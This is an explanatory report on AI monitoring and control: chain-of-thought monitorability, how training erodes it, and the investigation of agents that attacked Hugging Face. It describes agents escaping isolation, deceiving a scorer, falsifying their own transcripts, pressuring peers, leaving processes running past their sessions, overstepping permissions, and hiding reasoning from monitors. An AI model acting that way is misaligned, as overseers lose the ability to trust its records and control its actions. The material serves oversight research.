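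METR's *Notes* credits Vincent Cheng, Thomas Kwa and Neev Parikh with results from October 2025 that distinguish the two explanations somewhat better. Models tried to solve a maths problem in secret while working on a PhD-level biology problem. Monitors that could read the traces were better at detecting the maths when it took many tokens or was of a kind the model solved less often. The necessity argument predicts this pattern, since a model is less likely to solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning. However, detection also depended on the model's prompt.

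### Harmful acts that need little reasoning

An easy harmful act may leave nothing in the trace, because the model can plan it without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to an outside computer, to require planning. But they call it an open question whether the worst harms in general need difficult reasoning. They also expect a growing number of dangerous acts to become easy as people trust AI systems with more important work. A model that already controls a power station's settings would not need a clever plan to damage the station.

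OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder example, from a simulation based on employees' past coding tasks. The user had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. The model gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions. Choosing overly broad settings takes very little thought, but the choice was visible in the agent's actions, and OpenAI's monitor flagged it.

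A monitor that reads only actions can cover many cases where a reasoning trace is unhelpful. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would often be incriminating even without a trace. Sandbagging is an exception, because it can look like an honest mistake.

Testers can measure how much a model can do silently by stopping it from writing any reasoning, giving it tasks of different lengths and estimating a time horizon as usual. One such study, covering 43 benchmarks, found that GPT-5.5 could silently answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats testing a model's dangerous abilities without written reasoning as a requirement for any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe)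 that relies on traces. Without such tests, a developer can't tell which harmful acts the necessity argument covers.

### How training changes the trace

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers without grading the reasoning, so training doesn't directly reward reasoning traces for looking good. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can change. A developer may reward traces for being short, polite or free of alarming content. Training a model to give final answers that look good may also affect its traces, because the same parameters produce both. And if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix cheating, they may end up keeping the models whose cheating the monitor fails to detect.

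Rewarding only the answers is not completely safe either. This training ties the model less closely to human text than earlier training did, and after enough of it the trace may drift away from ordinary English.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect of rewarding short traces. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available parameters, to answer correctly in fewer tokens. Another AI model graded the traces from 0 to 4 on coverage and legibility, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two grades. On a set of hard science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The decline was small, and it came from training meant to save money rather than to hide anything.

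Training against a monitor did far more damage. The researchers trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to pass a programming exercise's visible tests while keeping a monitor from noticing when it cheated. They identified the cheating with hidden tests, and a monitor that read only the trace caught 1.4% of it.

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse both kinds of damage by rewarding a model when its trace carries information about its output. For one prompt x, they sample n traces z₁, …, zₙ, each with its output. The reward for a trace z and output o is:

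r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log((1/n) × Σₖ P(o | x, zₖ))]

Here |o| is the length of the output in tokens. The first logarithm is of the output's probability after its own trace, and the second is of its average probability after all the sampled traces, including its own. Suppose there are four traces, and the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the expression in brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the traces were interchangeable, the output would be equally likely after each one and the reward would be zero.

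A model could earn this reward by inventing a code in which, say, an extra comma means it is about to cheat. To discourage this, the researchers penalized the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given trace. They also concentrated the reward on the least informative traces, so that the model couldn't succeed by improving traces that were already good.

On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. With the small model that had learned to hide its cheating, the monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its false positive rate from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed almost two thirds of the cheats. It caught only 3.9% of cheats by a comparison model that the researchers rewarded just for writing longer traces. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model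 hasn't kept the ability to conceal its reasoning.

Tests of chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability try to measure that ability. A tester asks a model to solve a problem while reasoning in a certain way, for example in capital letters or without using a particular word. A model that can't do this probably can't keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning either. In METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability*, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open models on 240 reasoning traces that followed such instructions. On a separate set of tests, the average share of instructions the models followed rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

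The new rate is still low, and developers are unlikely to train for this ability on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian had not shown that more controllable models are harder to monitor. The result matters mainly because so little training was enough, which suggests that the models already had some of the ability and that a developer might strengthen it by accident. The rate for OpenAI's own models had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why.

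### OpenAI's monitorability tests

OpenAI published its monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025). To test a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer to the question they ask it, and Guan and colleagues get that answer in three ways.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers change | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
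| Process | Set a problem with only a few possible routes to the correct answer, such as a particular theorem | Signs that the model took one of these routes |
| Outcome-property | Set a task in which some property of the result is easy to establish, for example whether the agent cheated | Signs in the transcript that the result has this property |

A coding task that nobody can complete honestly is an outcome-property test. If the agent's program passes all the task's tests, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to find evidence of it.

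Intervention tests are more complicated, because chance also affects a model's answers. Suppose the model picks B in 30% of runs without a hint and in 60% of runs with a hint that favours B. The hint then accounts for half of the B answers in the second group, but nobody can tell which half. Researchers can only compare the share of these answers in which the monitor detects the hint's influence with the half that the hint must have influenced. They also tell the monitor that the model received the hint even when it did not, so that the monitor's instructions are the same for both groups and only the model's behaviour differs.

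Guan and colleagues score monitors with g-mean², which is the catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent runs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The best monitor of reward hacking on METR's MALT dataset has a catch rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it would score 0.87 × 0.95, or about 0.83.

G-mean² is useful for comparing models because, unlike the common alternative F1, it doesn't depend on how often each model misbehaves. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. If 90% of runs contain misbehaviour, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of about 0.95 but a g-mean² of zero, because it never clears a run that has no misbehaviour. But because g-mean² doesn't account for how common misbehaviour is, a monitor can score 0.98 and still raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour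 is rare.

In the original results, monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. Monitors that saw all three generally did best. Longer traces were also easier to monitor, so developers can make monitoring easier by running a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model has similar ability when run this way, but computing costs are higher. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

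Guan and colleagues found monitorability quite low when monitors had only actions or short traces to read, and they doubted whether people could rely on such monitoring for future systems.

### Whether the tests measure detection of harm

In 2026, researchers who had worked with the released tests objected that only the outcome-property tests show how well a monitor detects harmful actions. At best, an intervention test shows whether a model mentions what influenced its answer, and a process test shows whether it writes out its steps. A model could reliably do both on science questions and still leave sabotage out of its written reasoning.

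The objection is mostly right, but detecting misbehaviour and detecting an influence on an answer can overlap. In one of its intervention tests, OpenAI adds text telling the model that it will not be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. In one trace, the model reasoned its way to a deliberately wrong answer. A monitor that notices this has detected misbehaviour as well as an influence on the answer.

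Guan and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They argue that as models become better behaved, testers will see too little misbehaviour to measure how well monitors detect it. Neutral tests would still provide some information then, and for the models they studied, results on neutral tests were correlated with results on tests for misbehaviour. That correlation may not last, because a model that learned to hide only its misbehaviour would still score well on neutral tests.

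The critics also found practical problems. A hint is informative only if it changes a model's answers often enough, so researchers discard the questions where it doesn't. For three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, this left about 16% of a set of hard science questions and 3% to 5% of a set of maths problems. The remaining questions differed between models, so two models' scores may come from largely different sets of questions. Anthropic has said that hint tests had become less informative for newer Claude models, which seldom used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that such tests have stopped working.

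Outcome-property tests can also mislabel runs. OpenAI makes some coding tasks "impossible" by limiting solutions to a fraction of the length of a known one. One task had a limit of 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a valid solution of 93. OpenAI's method would label that run as cheating, so a monitor that correctly found no cheating would be scored as wrong. When the limit was absurdly short, the model sometimes decided it was a typo and changed the limit. The critics leaned towards calling this cheating but did not think it was clear-cut.

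### From METR's finding to GPT-6 Astra

In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It found that these models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The most important evidence was information from the companies that the models' architecture prevented any of them from carrying out long chains of serial reasoning without writing it down. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and obtained statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning traces to look legible.

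A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model trying to defeat the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A model that needed to write similar notes in its trace would therefore have been much easier to catch than the researcher was.

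In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra at most trace lengths. Monitors that read everything also generally did worse, while those that read only actions did better. These results don't cover the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

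Some of that last improvement came from poorer concealment rather than greater openness. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well.

Most of the decline came from short traces. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, most of the gap disappeared. A gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion could sway a medical answer. In these cases, the traces contained a rationale that made the answer look independent of the intervention, although the intervention had influenced it.

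Astra also had far more control over its reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the correct answer. This shows that a trace may have little to do with the answer when the question is easy. It doesn't refute the necessity argument, because recalling a name takes little serial reasoning.

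The range of tasks that count as easy had grown too. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of silently solving a maths problem that takes people about 30 minutes. That estimate may be too high if similar problems appeared in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar figure from a wider set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes and possibly as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. Its researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. Subramani found in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that Astra could silently answer some questions in which each step depends on the last, though it failed at others. Sol did badly on all the examples Subramani selected.

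The 50% horizon may be too lenient a safety limit. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did in Kwa and colleagues' tests of agents, a model with a silent horizon of 30 minutes would still succeed about one time in five at tasks of two and a half hours, and a dangerous act may need to succeed only once. However, success may fall faster on silent tasks, and an agent working over many steps can't always avoid writing.

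OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write down. It told the model to solve maths problems in secret. A monitor that could read everything and was looking for irrelevant maths always detected the work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion was probably limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

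Mowshowitz rejects this conclusion, using the notebook example. An agent may need to write out its plan without having to write anything incriminating. The maths test is also an unusually favourable case for the monitor, because it was looking for a known kind of work and maths is hard to disguise. Plans for sabotage inside a large software project, by contrast, can consist mostly of ordinary remarks about software.

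OpenAI's sabotage tests partly support each side. Astra was much better than Sol at completing a secret sabotage task without alerting a monitor that read only the trace. But Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, designed for the test, that could also read its actions. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. In another test, Astra shortened its trace disproportionately just because it knew a monitor would read it. OpenAI had not seen Sol do this.

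METR's finding therefore still holds fairly well for the hardest tasks, but it now covers less of what a leading model can do. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, which passes information through some of the same layers more than once before the model chooses a token. This saves computing power, but it also bears on the premise that long reasoning has to pass through writing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher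 quoted in Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

How serious this is depends on how often the model repeats its layers. If a model has 100 layers and runs half of them twice, the longest chain of steps it can take without writing grows from 100 to 150. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that a larger model without repeated layers would have a similar effect. A model that repeats layers still writes, but it can do more computation before each token, so it may need fewer tokens. With thousands of repetitions per token, it might hardly need to write.

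*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes that Astra's silent reasoning is still bounded, and that OpenAI has probably limited the repetitions to keep the depth of that reasoning close to that of existing models. Pachocki has publicly given a similar reassurance. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces played no part. It found that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without writing.

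Mowshowitz accepts that greater general ability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Based on the trend in earlier models, he would expect a silent horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, and Astra's is well above that. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning made traces less controllable, whereas Astra's became more controllable as this training went on. He suspects that something else changed, and mentions training data that discusses trace monitoring as one possibility. He also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it. This could be a sign of concealment, but many of those tests may just require less writing.

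Bounding the depth of computation for each token may not be enough to limit silent reasoning in some recurrent designs. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the results stored by the same layer, so information can't move from later layers to earlier ones without passing through the text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some recurrent designs let early passes on a new token read results from later passes on previous tokens. The model could then continue its silent reasoning from one token to the next. It would still have to produce tokens to do this, but they could be meaningless filler.

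Outsiders can't tell whether this applies to a given model without details that companies usually keep secret. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure, based on work at Google DeepMind, of how much serial reasoning an architecture allows between points where a reader could inspect it. Redwood wants companies to share such information openly. A figure for Astra would show whether its architecture still requires the model to write out long reasoning, but not whether a monitor would recognise a dangerous plan in that text.

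## Incomplete and falsified records after an incident

Every monitor depends on observability, which is how completely and reliably a company records a system's activity for later inspection. An unfaithful reasoning trace can mislead a monitor even when it is recorded perfectly, but it still shows what the model wrote. If the record itself is false, the monitor may be judging actions that never took place.

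UK AISI describes oversight as the ability to track what agents are doing while in use and, after an incident, to understand what happened. Both draw on the same records, but investigators are in a worse position than monitors because they can't go back and record what was missed.

A logging system that loses evidence at random does limited damage, because the monitor's catch rate falls in proportion to the loss and a tester who knows about the losses can allow for them. An agent that tampers with its own record chooses which lines to remove. It could delete the one line that shows what it did from a transcript of ten thousand, leaving a record that is 99.99% complete but useless for detecting the act.

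### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each had to exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, many with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal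 model" and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages in a service all the agents used to install software, and asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this unauthorised message board.

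The agents worked out the correct flags within hours and could have got full marks by submitting them. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of the work on the board went into finding a way to deceive the scorer.

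The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find records of earlier runs or other information about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents gave several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

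Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using its access but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had by then found a general way to fool the scorer.

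OpenAI had already dealt with an earlier message board. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software service, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which by its account erased all the messages agents had left there. The switch was a sensible security measure, but it destroyed evidence. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. Within two days after it, agents had set up new boards.

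### What was false and what was missing

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, were partly false, showing something other than what the agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But the AI model they used for the search missed some cases they already knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the board, so the true number is probably higher. If the search found 70% of the cases, for example, the true number would be about 137, or more than 10% of the transcripts.

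Many more agents considered tampering. The investigators found clear interest in tampering in at least 20% of the transcripts, or about 50% under looser criteria. Whenever an agent explained its motive, the stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person.

The agents showed little interest in changing their reasoning traces, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen those too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The investigation was much easier because the agents openly discussed in their traces what they wanted to falsify and why. An agent that expected people to investigate might be more careful.

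More ambitious tampering might have left no sign in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely, because the crude tests they saw are far from falsification that removes all evidence of itself, and they would have expected to find some cases in between. This argument is reasonable if agents improve in small steps. It is weaker if agents share their discoveries, because one agent's success can then spread to hundreds of others within hours, so the intermediate stage may be short.

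The argument also covers only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had gained further access to its systems by 19 July, and it did not copy the message board for the investigators until 20 July. Agents could therefore have altered old messages before anybody saved them. The investigators thought this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and the observed attempts had failed.

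Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the environments the agents worked in were sometimes reset to an earlier state. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

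This is a good check, because an agent would have to alter both records consistently to defeat it. But the sample was only 100 messages, so even if the investigators had traced every one, agents outside the dataset could still have written up to about 3% of the messages. The check also doesn't cover communication elsewhere. Some agents shared files through outside services, though the investigators think these carried only a small part of the relevant traffic.

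### Coordination between runs

Monitors usually score each run separately, but when agents cooperate, the explanation for one agent's actions may be in another agent's transcript. On the message board, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the task, so that others could learn from them. One agent wanted to keep its remaining budget but seems to have given in after another told it that the result would "save hundreds". A monitor that saw only the volunteer's actions might have mistaken the outcome for an ordinary crash.

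A plan can also outlast the run in which it began. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of them further. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the new agent. Some agents left programs running that were meant to report to the board after the agents' own runs had ended, when their transcripts could no longer record anything.

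The agents' shared files show the problem with looking at one piece at a time. The investigators identified 5,855 files on the board, which the agents had split into more than a million fragments. A single fragment is a meaningless string of characters, so the investigators had to reassemble the fragments before they could decode 4,489 of the files.

Single transcripts were still often revealing in this incident. Agents wrote excitedly about finding the board, and a monitor with access to one agent's reasoning could have flagged this without seeing any other run. But it would have had trouble telling whether ten agents or a thousand were involved, and therefore how urgently someone needed to act.

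Looking at many runs together can also reveal a pattern that is too weak to see in any one of them. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. It would flag about 60 out of 1,200 innocent runs, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 15. If it flagged 120, no single flag would be convincing, because innocent runs alone could account for half of them, but chance could hardly explain the total. A company would still have to find out why the number had risen, because the runs may not be independent. For example, a broken tool could make hundreds of innocent agents behave oddly at once. A signal from many agents together also led OpenAI to open its security investigation on 5 July, because their combined traffic had caused the outage.

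To connect runs, an investigator needs to know which agent wrote which message. Any agent could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which allowed others to check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. At least 19 agents published keys and together signed 429 messages. The investigators had no equivalent check on the transcripts they received. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no evidence that it had.

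### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if they averaged one million tokens, the whole set would come to about a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read it. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, an AI model could read the set in a few minutes.

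The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents, which often managed other agents, selected a few passages for people to examine. Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often-unreliable" but say they had to defer to them substantially. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

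Some of the errors were basic. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious action a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action. Neither analysis agent clearly lied, but a summary like this could make an attack look more innocent than it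 was. The investigators also worried that the summaries made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a particularly awkward choice of reader because copies of it had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and thought that reading about agents helping one another might have encouraged it to do so. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. A different model might have had less reason to protect the agents, though it could have made the same ordinary mistakes.

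These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents using the main board requires little interpretation, because it comes from a plain text search that returned 1,196 transcripts. Judging the agents' motives requires much more interpretation, and estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering differ by a factor of more than two depending on the criteria. Confirming that something happened is also easier than confirming that it didn't, because people read few passages beyond those the analysis agents selected.

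The choice of transcripts also limited what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but not what share of the agents on the board joined in. At that stage the investigators also believed that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the larger set on their third visit that it was the name of the coordinator, an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments.

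Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, and that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI models. A larger team could check more of the most important passages but still couldn't read a billion words.

### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed.

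OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

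The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how its internal model had been trained and used. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to researchers, so nobody inside or outside the company could query it further.

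Critics objected that these terms made real independence impossible. The company under investigation had chosen the dates, supplied the records and kept the right to edit what the public would read. The investigators also had a reason to keep a good relationship with it, since they would need its cooperation again.

Wijk and colleagues largely concede this last point. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They say this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI answered questions openly, supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when they raised questions about the data and noted that it was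 incomplete. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This offers some further protection, because if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, they could have said so there even if they couldn't reveal what it was. The statement can't make up for questions they never had permission to ask. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but hardly any evidence about how well OpenAI protected itself or responded.

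This difference matters because the report is not only for researchers. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Lawmakers deciding whether companies need stricter safeguards would also want to know why the existing ones failed.

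### Questions for later investigations

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a framework for independently investigating agents' propensities after an incident. It covers which questions to answer, what access investigators might need and how to share the findings. The Hugging Face investigation addressed only some of these questions.

| Question in METR's framework | Hugging Face investigation |
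|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and what instructions did they have? | Included |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Included, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| How did the agents reason about it? | Included |
| Did they conceal their actions or work together? | Included |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern of incidents? | Left out |
| Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances? | Left out |
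| How did the behaviour arise in training, and how could the developer address it? | Left out |

Transcripts of one incident aren't enough to answer the questions that the investigation left out, such as whether an agent would do something worse. To find that out, an investigator has to put the same model in a similar situation, change one feature and see what happens. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, study complete transcripts or environments and interview staff. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine researchers in some depth and could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

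METR wants to know whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, and whether it appeared suddenly. One OpenAI researcher said a possible cause was that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains why they obeyed requests from strangers on a message board, changing the benchmark would not solve the problem. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

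Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies, with the same access as employees, before anything goes wrong. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the proposal, since it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. But the internal model was not meant for release, so testing only before release would never have included it.

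METR also agreed in September 2026 to carry out an investigation at Anthropic. METR's list of updates showed no findings from it by 23 November, but the list is incomplete and omits the Hugging Face report.

### Protecting the record

According to *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. In one case Rein cites, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

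This evidence is useful only if agents can't tamper with it. Rein therefore argues that companies should treat the tools that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, as they would a password system, where a single weakness can defeat many other protections. Companies often build logging tools to help programmers find faults, and those programmers don't expect a program to falsify its own log.

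Rein also wants companies to treat transcripts, reasoning and other output from agents as untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker might have written. A false passage could deceive whoever reads it. If the reader is an AI model, the text might also change how it behaves. Wijk and colleagues feared this when they gave the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The July incident suggests that storing records out of an agent's reach is necessary but not enough. Some agents realised that the logs in their working environment were not the authoritative copy and that deleting them would achieve little. But false passages reached the transcripts that OpenAI kept elsewhere. Secure storage prevents later changes to a record, but it can't correct information that was already false when it arrived.

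A second record from a source the agent doesn't control can help reveal such a falsehood. Hugging Face kept its own account of the attack, including the date it cut off the agents' access. The transcripts show the same date, which gives some independent support for both records. But an agent that harms only the company running it may leave no outside victim with records to compare.

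## From monitoring results to a judgement about a company's risk

A good monitor and a reliable record show what agents did in the monitored runs. Whether a company has its agents under control also depends on how many runs go unmonitored, how staff respond to alarms, and how capable the company's unreleased models are. Outsiders can usually learn these things only from the company.

### Why METR assesses companies as well as models

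METR used to assess one model at a time, usually around its release. That timing works for assessing the risk that customers will misuse a product, but it comes late for risks that arise inside the developer, because companies use their strongest models internally first. On 15 July 2026, for instance, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risks.

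Many of the relevant facts are also about a company rather than a model. A company may use one system to monitor several models and have the same security team respond to all of its alarms. Two companies with equally capable agents can give them very different permissions.

In late 2025, METR set out a plan to assess each company's risk of losing control as a whole, repeat the assessments periodically, and combine them into a public account of the industry. Besides testing the most advanced models, METR planned to use evidence of real-world effects, extrapolate from past progress, and request information from the companies. Its evaluation of GPT-5, which supplemented METR's own tests with OpenAI's answers to a checklist, inspired the new approach.

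Periodic assessments also leave gaps, because a company can start using a stronger model the day after the assessors leave. Their conclusion about risk therefore has to include a forecast of how long it will hold.

### Means, motive and opportunity

The three questions in METR's assessment, about agents' abilities, their propensities and the safeguards against them, correspond to means, motive and opportunity in a criminal investigation. An agent needs all three to do serious harm deliberately, so a company can argue that its risk is low by showing that its agents lack at least one of them.

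For early models, a company could argue that the risk was low because the models lacked the means to do harm. That argument fails once agents can do weeks of skilled work, and the company then has to show that its agents wouldn't try to do harm or that they wouldn't succeed. Showing that they wouldn't try is difficult, because models often behave better when they recognise a test. The company therefore has to rely more on showing that its agents have little opportunity to do harm, and monitoring is one of the main ways to limit that opportunity.

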